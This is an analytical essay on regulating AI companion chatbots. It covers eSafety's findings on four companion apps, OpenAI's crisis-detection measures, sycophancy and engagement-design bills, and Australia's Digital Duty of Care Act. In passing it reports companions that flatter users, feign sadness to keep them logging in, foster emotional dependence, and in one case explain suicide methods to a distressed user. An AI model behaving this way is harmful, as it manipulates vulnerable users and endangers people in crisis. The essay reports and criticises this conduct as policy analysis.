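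Monitoring was also incomplete. Chub AI and Nomi did not check both users' messages and the chatbot's output across all their models, and Chai did not check output across all of its models. These companies also cannot rely on users to report problems, because companion chats are private and the only person who could report a dangerous reply is often the person in crisis. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide during the three months, while Chai confirmed 28 and Nomi two, though differences in size may explain part of the gap.

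Crisis referral has unusually broad support. ITIF opposes most of the other restrictions discussed here but endorses this one, and lists seven more states with similar rules, including Oregon, Georgia and Washington. A referral costs little to provide and lets the user continue the conversation. It can still fail if the system misses indirect signs of distress or the user ignores the message.

### OpenAI's approach

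OpenAI tries to do more than show users in crisis a phone number. In September 2025 it began switching to its reasoning models in some conversations that showed acute distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI said these models applied safety guidelines more consistently. Parents who use its controls can receive an alert if the system detects that their child is in acute distress, and OpenAI has proposed contacting emergency services if it can't reach a parent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

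Fraser and colleagues regard this as the most sophisticated attempt so far to deal with harmful relationships, because it tries to move the user towards a safer model or another person. They also report that OpenAI admits the main difficulty is detecting distress reliably. If the system misses a case, someone goes without help, and a false alarm could expose a teenager's private thoughts to a parent. ITIF raises a related concern about laws that would give parents access to chat logs, noting that some children confide in chatbots because they don't feel safe talking at home. An alert reveals less than a full log but carries some of the same risk.

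Fraser and colleagues show the scale of the problem with a figure of 0.15%, which they wrongly describe as a share of *interactions* on ChatGPT. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, OpenAI's figure was the share of weekly *users* whose conversations showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million people at the time. The two measures can differ widely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do.

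The paper's weekly estimate still holds, since each of the 1.2 million users must have had at least one such conversation. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so the same rate would give about 1.35 million people.

OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for difficult mental health conversations, though OpenAI both set the standards and measured the results. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes meant to recognise risk that emerges over time, which is a sensible priority given how long some of the fatal exchanges lasted. However, no law requires OpenAI to keep these measures, and outsiders can't easily check how consistently it applies them.

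### Design that encourages dependence

Ciriello's 2025 paper *Artificial companionship: the hedgehog's dilemma, rewaxed* takes its title from the philosopher Schopenhauer's fable about the pain that comes with human closeness, in which animals huddle together for warmth but prick each other with their spines. Fraser and colleagues cite the paper when they argue that companies have a commercial incentive to remove this pain. An AI companion is always available, affirms what the user says and asks for nothing in return. They worry that young people who get used to this may expect the same from other people.

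A company that charges for intimacy earns more the longer a user stays, and the conversations give it valuable personal data. If the user becomes isolated or distressed, the user, their family and public services bear the consequences. Fraser and colleagues compare this to pollution, where a factory keeps the profit and its neighbours bear the damage. On this view, a company can cause harm without bad intent, and one that voluntarily made its companion less absorbing would risk losing customers to a competitor that didn't.

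This explains why a company might encourage dependence, but not how often users become dependent. Fraser and colleagues concede that the frequency is unsettled and that psychologists disagree about whether the term applies to chatbot relationships. ITIF calls the "addiction" narrative unsupported by research. The best available figure is OpenAI's, reported by Platformer: 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. That is another 1.2 million people, some of whom may also be among those expressing suicidal intent. Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, the figure can't be applied to apps that people download specifically for companionship.

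Gamification, which Ciriello wants the law to cover, is easier to regulate than attachment because it consists of identifiable features. ITIF gives the example of a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user fails to log in every day. A Colorado measure, HB 1263, prohibits giving users points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement. ITIF would rather require parental controls, so each family can decide. Parental controls could work for a 12-year-old with attentive parents, but they wouldn't protect a lonely adult.

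Constant affirmation is harder to prohibit. Bills in New York and California would restrict "sycophancy", or telling users what they want to hear. ITIF objects that the term is vague, because one user may find a reply polite where another finds it flattering. This is a fair criticism of the drafting. ITIF also argues for leaving the feature alone because a study in *Science* found that people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice. But the finding supports Ciriello's side at least as well, because it suggests that competition will reward flattery that harms users.

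### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

New York requires providers to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California requires providers to tell children, and to tell adults whenever a reasonable person might be misled. It also requires them to remind minors every three hours to take a break, according to ITIF.

Most users already know they are talking to a chatbot, and Fraser and colleagues explain that some deliberately treat it as human because this makes the experience richer. These rules, however, assume that people become attached because they forget what they are talking to. Reminders may therefore do little to prevent attachment, just as a notice on every page of a novel would do little to stop readers crying over characters they know are invented.

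The three-hour interval is also a problem, because someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes several times a day might see the opening notice each time but never the later reminder, however dependent they become. ITIF expects users to dismiss the notices as they do cookie banners. Fraser and colleagues still think the notices are worthwhile, since they cost little and may help some people. They would be most useful against the false claims of "genuine empathy" that Ciriello criticised in 2024, because those claims could mislead users about what the product is.

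### Relational measures and the harm of removing a companion

The Australian Code contains few relational measures. Providers must consider published safety guidance when they assess risk, so Fraser and colleagues suggest that eSafety could issue guidance on dependency, or on steering distressed users towards human help, without rewriting the Code. This would probably achieve less than they hope, because providers would still be assessing the risk that children will generate restricted material, and dependency can develop without such material. A firm duty to limit dependency would need a change to the Code or another law.

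Reinecke and colleagues reach a similar position, although they are sceptical of age limits. They want restrictions on human-like and engagement-maximising features in AI used by under-16s, whether or not the product offers romance. These rules would apply to ChatGPT as well as Replika, and young people could keep using both. The rules would not cover adults, whom Ciriello also wants to protect.

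Any of these rules could cause harm if a company complied by changing a companion overnight, as Replika's users found in 2023. Users reacted similarly when OpenAI reduced the emotional and personal qualities they had liked in GPT-4o. Some reported a sense of loss, and the company brought back intimacy features while strengthening its safety measures. Fraser and colleagues want companies to introduce changes gradually and give notice, but the Code doesn't require either. It requires high-risk providers to assess changes that would significantly increase the risk of children generating restricted material, but has no equivalent rule for changes that take a companion away.

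## Regulators, penalties and a duty of care

In his April 2025 article on Nomi, Ciriello called on regulators to fine providers and shut down repeat offenders. He noted that eSafety had not yet acted against any companion app. Within a year eSafety had an enforceable code for these apps and had questioned four of the companies that make them.

### eSafety's notices and the companies' responses

eSafety registered the codes that cover AI chatbots on 9 September 2025. In October it sent transparency notices, which require a company to explain how it deals with particular harms, to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The codes took effect on 9 March 2026, and eSafety published its findings the same month.

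By then three of the companies had changed what they offered in Australia. Character.AI had removed chat for under-18s, which did the most for children. Chub AI had withdrawn its service, so adults lost access too. Chai had started requiring a subscription, which is a weaker barrier because a teenager may be able to pay through a parent's account. Nomi had only promised further age checks.

eSafety welcomed these moves and reported no fines. The notices and the approaching codes probably influenced the companies, but they were not the only pressure. Character.AI was also revising its safety policies amid lawsuits over users' mental health, as Fraser and colleagues point out.

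A company risks the largest fines only if eSafety has directed it to comply with a code and it disobeys. The maximum fine was A$49.5 million in March 2026 and rose to A$54.6 million by the middle of the year. eSafety has said it will take enforcement action where non-compliance is systemic.

This is milder than what Ciriello asked for. A warning lets a small company fix a fault before facing a ruinous fine, and most faults in age checks can wait that long. But a chatbot that explains suicide methods to a distressed user can do irreversible harm before the regulator issues any direction.

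### Co-regulation, legislation and self-regulation

Fraser and colleagues compare three ways of holding providers accountable for their products. The Australian Code uses co-regulation, in which industry drafts the rules and a regulator approves and enforces them. New York and California passed ordinary legislation, while OpenAI regulates itself.

| Rules | Who writes them | What the provider must report | Who can act on a breach |
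|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Code | Industry, with eSafety's approval | Annual compliance reports to eSafety | eSafety |
| California law | State legislature | Its suicide protocol, and annual figures on crisis referrals | Injured users, through the courts |
| New York law | State legislature | No comparable reports | The attorney general; users' right to sue is doubtful |
| OpenAI's policies | OpenAI | Whatever it chooses to publish | Only OpenAI |

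Fraser and colleagues consider Australia's co-regulation model the most balanced. Legislatures can act quickly and with democratic authority, but they may lack technical expertise, and statutes are hard to update. OpenAI knows what is technically feasible and can change its product quickly, but nobody else can enforce its promises. Co-regulation uses the industry's knowledge and backs the resulting rules with penalties.

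Ciriello has an honorary advisory role at eSafety, the regulator that administers the Code. The paper discloses this and states that the role involved no access to confidential information and did not constrain the analysis. The paper criticizes the Code for neglecting dependency, which supports the claim that the analysis was not constrained. The role is still relevant to the paper's recommendation of the Australian model to other countries.

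The main danger of co-regulation is regulatory capture, in which a regulator works so closely with an industry that it comes to serve the industry's interests. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge the risk but propose no specific safeguard against it. Industry drafted the Code, which does little about the features that keep users attached and paying. Although this looks like capture, a more ordinary explanation is that eSafety's powers were already mainly about harmful content.

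Lawsuits let victims act when a regulator is captured or inactive. Fraser and colleagues write that both American statutes let victims sue for damages. This is clearer for California, because New York's law appears to leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. Lawsuits over chatbots have already helped to prompt the new laws. But they are expensive and stressful, and they usually begin after the harm has happened. A bereaved family would have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is difficult when the person had other serious problems.

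California's narrow reporting duty requires providers to publish their protocol for suicidal users and tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count doesn't include users in crisis whom the system missed. Fraser and colleagues suggest that coroners could also record whether chatbot use was connected to a suicide. This would help establish how common such deaths are, but it wouldn't make any company answerable for them.

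The Australian Code requires more continuous supervision. Providers must offer a complaints process, refer appropriate complaints to eSafety, answer its inquiries promptly and appoint dedicated trust and safety staff to prevent and respond to harm on the service. Nomi and Chub AI told eSafety that they had no such staff and no moderators. They also had not deliberately tested all their models for weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Ciriello's Nomi test was a small red-teaming exercise.

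A safety team paid by the company may struggle to stop a profitable feature. Fraser and colleagues accept this but argue that a required team at least gives safety a recognised place in the organisation. They also warn that complaints processes and annual reports can become mere formalities. A company could file every report on time and still sell a product that isolates its users.

Platforms that distribute AI models, including cloud marketplaces such as Microsoft Azure, must require their customers to follow the Code, accept complaints from end users and report to eSafety. Fraser and colleagues read "customers" as covering both the companies that supply models and the developers who build apps with them. A single platform can therefore reach many small developers whom eSafety might never find. It has less influence once a developer has downloaded a model, because it can close the developer's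 account but can't take the model back.

### The case for a duty of care

Fraser and colleagues want governments to combine the best parts of these systems, but they don't think this would be enough. Existing rules mostly name particular dangers, such as suicide instructions or sexual content for children, and tell companies how to manage them. But the harms of companionship can develop over months from individually harmless replies, and they are hard to predict because they emerge from a very large number of private conversations.

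For example, a list of risks written a year before Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 might have included sexual content, but probably not grief at losing it. A general duty of care would have required Luka to consider foreseeable harm from the removal, whether or not that harm was listed.

The argument for a duty of care is that providers profit from users' reliance, while others bear most of any harm it causes. Providers also have unusual power over these users because they control both the companion and the record of what users have told it.

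Fraser and colleagues argue that those who benefit from other people's reliance should owe them something in return. They find this principle in many areas of law, including consumer, employment and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). An employer, for example, has power over working conditions and must take care that they are safe. Companion providers have gained comparable power over people's emotional lives but do not yet have a matching legal responsibility.

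Their proposed duty would require providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Specific rules on known dangers would remain in force. Industry and regulators would develop guidance together, but following it would not be enough to prove that a provider had met its duty.

The two parts would require very different things of a company. A lonely man might pay for a companion, talk to it for four hours a day and say that he is happy. Reasonable steps might include watching for signs of distress and making sure the chatbot never discourages him from seeing friends. His best interests might require the company to persuade him to use the product less, or to cancel his subscription. The company would also have to decide what is good for him, perhaps against his stated wishes.

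The case for the first part is strong. Companies can foresee that some users will be suicidal or deeply attached, and they control the product those users talk to. The second part needs more argument than the paper gives it. Fraser and colleagues cite Frei and Sparzynski, who favour a similar fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty that a trustee owes to a beneficiary. However, unlike a typical trustee, a subscription business often earns more when the people it serves become more dependent, so a duty of loyalty could require it to change how it makes money.

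### Uncertain liability and the British precedent

Companies would object that they can't comply with a duty when nobody has specified what it requires. A cautious provider might remove features that most adults use safely, or leave the country. Fraser and colleagues expect this opposition and reply that courts already know how to limit open-ended duties, using concepts such as reasonableness and unconscionability, a doctrine against taking unfair advantage of someone in a weak position.

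This reply only partly answers the objection. Judges are used to assessing reasonableness, but they have little experience applying it to artificial relationships, and there is still little evidence on what makes a companion harmful. A company that wanted to behave responsibly would find no agreed limits on how affectionate its chatbot may be or how long a user may safely talk to it.

According to Fraser and colleagues, the United Kingdom first aimed for a broad duty of care for online platforms, but under pressure to define companies' liabilities, it legislated a set of fairly specific rules instead. A company that follows the rules gains protection from liability. Fraser and colleagues call the result "risk regulation by another name" and don't want companion chatbots regulated the same way.

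Under the British approach, companies know what to do and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can check whether they have done it. But a company can remain protected after it discovers a danger that the rules don't mention. Negligence law often takes a middle course, treating compliance with an industry standard as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof. Applied to companions, this would protect most companies that followed good guidance, but not one that had seen in its own chat logs that the guidance was failing.

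That would fit Fraser and colleagues' proposal, but they call the relationship between the general duty and specific rules the "central challenge" and leave a full theory of digital duties of care for future work. They also do not say how a regulator would turn their broad idea of vulnerability, which depends on a person's circumstances and can change over time, into something a company could apply.

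### Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, about 15 months after Ciriello said in August 2025 that he doubted the government would legislate within 10 or 20 years. The government had published a draft on 8 September. The Act covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps, according to *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) by the American network ABC News.

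The government's description of the duty closely resembles the first half of the academic proposal. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* describes a duty for online services to take "reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable online harms", but not a duty to act in users' best interests. The government therefore seems to have chosen the part that is easier to defend.

One amendment deals directly with companionship. In October the House of Representatives added to the bill's list of harms any chatbot conduct that both imitates emotional closeness and encourages a child to depend on the chatbot instead of other people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). The independent MP Kate Chaney proposed the amendment, and the government supported it. Children could still use chatbots, according to Telecompaper's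 *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

This wording addresses the biggest gap in the Australian Code by counting dependency as a harm even if the chatbot produces nothing sexual or violent. It also describes behaviour, so it could apply to ChatGPT as well as Replika. But it protects only children, and both conditions have to be met. A regulator might find it easy to show that a chatbot was affectionate, but much harder to show that it encouraged a particular child to replace friends with it.

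Companies will also have to assess their risks in writing every year and identify major design changes that create new harms, Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. This could help users like those who lost their Replika partners, if eSafety counts removing a feature as a design change. Smalley's example is endless scrolling, a feature that companies add.

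The Act will also replace the system of industry codes that Fraser and colleagues recommended as a template, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). Co-regulation may continue in another form, since the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) includes codes, audits and dispute resolution among the government's proposals.

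Under the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the duty of care would begin 12 months after the bill became law, which would mean late 2027. Some of the Act's other powers already apply. For example, eSafety can now order the removal or blocking of apps designed mainly to create fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

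Those powers meet a small part of Ciriello's August 2025 request for laws on impersonation without consent. The Act does more about addictive design, because the annual risk assessments must cover "addictive tools". Its best-known remedy, the right to turn off recommendation algorithms, will do little for users of a companion app that has no feed. Deceptive advertising remains mainly a matter for general consumer law. Ciriello also asked for a duty, like the American one, to detect suicidal users of any age and refer them to help, but press accounts of the Act describe no equivalent.

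#### Lawsuits and larger fines

The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, obtained two changes that strengthen the Act. One is a private right to sue. The original framework aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated way to seek compensation afterwards, as Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said in a media release (quoted in So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*).

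The right may be of limited use to people who have become dependent on a companion. Taylor (2026) writes in *Digital duty of care laws* that claims could concern "recognised psychological harm". A user who develops a diagnosed illness might have a case, but one who has gradually stopped seeing friends and has no diagnosis would probably find it harder to claim. Ciriello is most worried about this second kind of harm.

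The other change raised the maximum fine from the government's proposed A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. Information Age describes the new limit as A$109 million or up to 5%. On that reading, the percentage produces a larger fine only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. Even the original figure would ruin a small companion start-up. Collecting the fine is the harder problem, because such a company may have no office or assets in Australia.

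The government has said the law won't cover low-risk small businesses, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, gave a café's website as an example. A companion app company should not be exempt merely because it has few employees, since Nomi's record shows that a small company can sell a high-risk product.

#### The objection that eSafety will have too much power

The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the legislation "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vaguely defined harms and very large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* also objected that the draft left too much power with the communications minister. eSafety rejected the warning about free speech, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects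 warning of internet bill chilling free speech*.

eSafety itself drew similar complaints. In *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban*, the Institute of Public Affairs accused the government of using broader powers for "regulatory fishing expeditions". The think tank was discussing a separate bill on children's social media accounts, but the concern applies equally to a regulator that enforces an open-ended duty.

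The censorship objection is more persuasive for social media, where deleting a post silences a person who wanted to speak to others, than for companion apps. A provider that stops its chatbot from telling a teenager to give up on friends is changing its own product. The objection is still somewhat persuasive where adults want lawful sexual role-play, because a provider facing large fines may remove it to be safe.

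Privacy is the more serious concern with companion apps. A provider that must prevent dependency has to detect it, most obviously by analysing intimate conversations. Ciriello has warned since 2024 that these apps record whatever users tell them. A duty of care could give companies a legal reason to examine those records more closely, unless lawmakers also limit what companies may keep and how they may use it.
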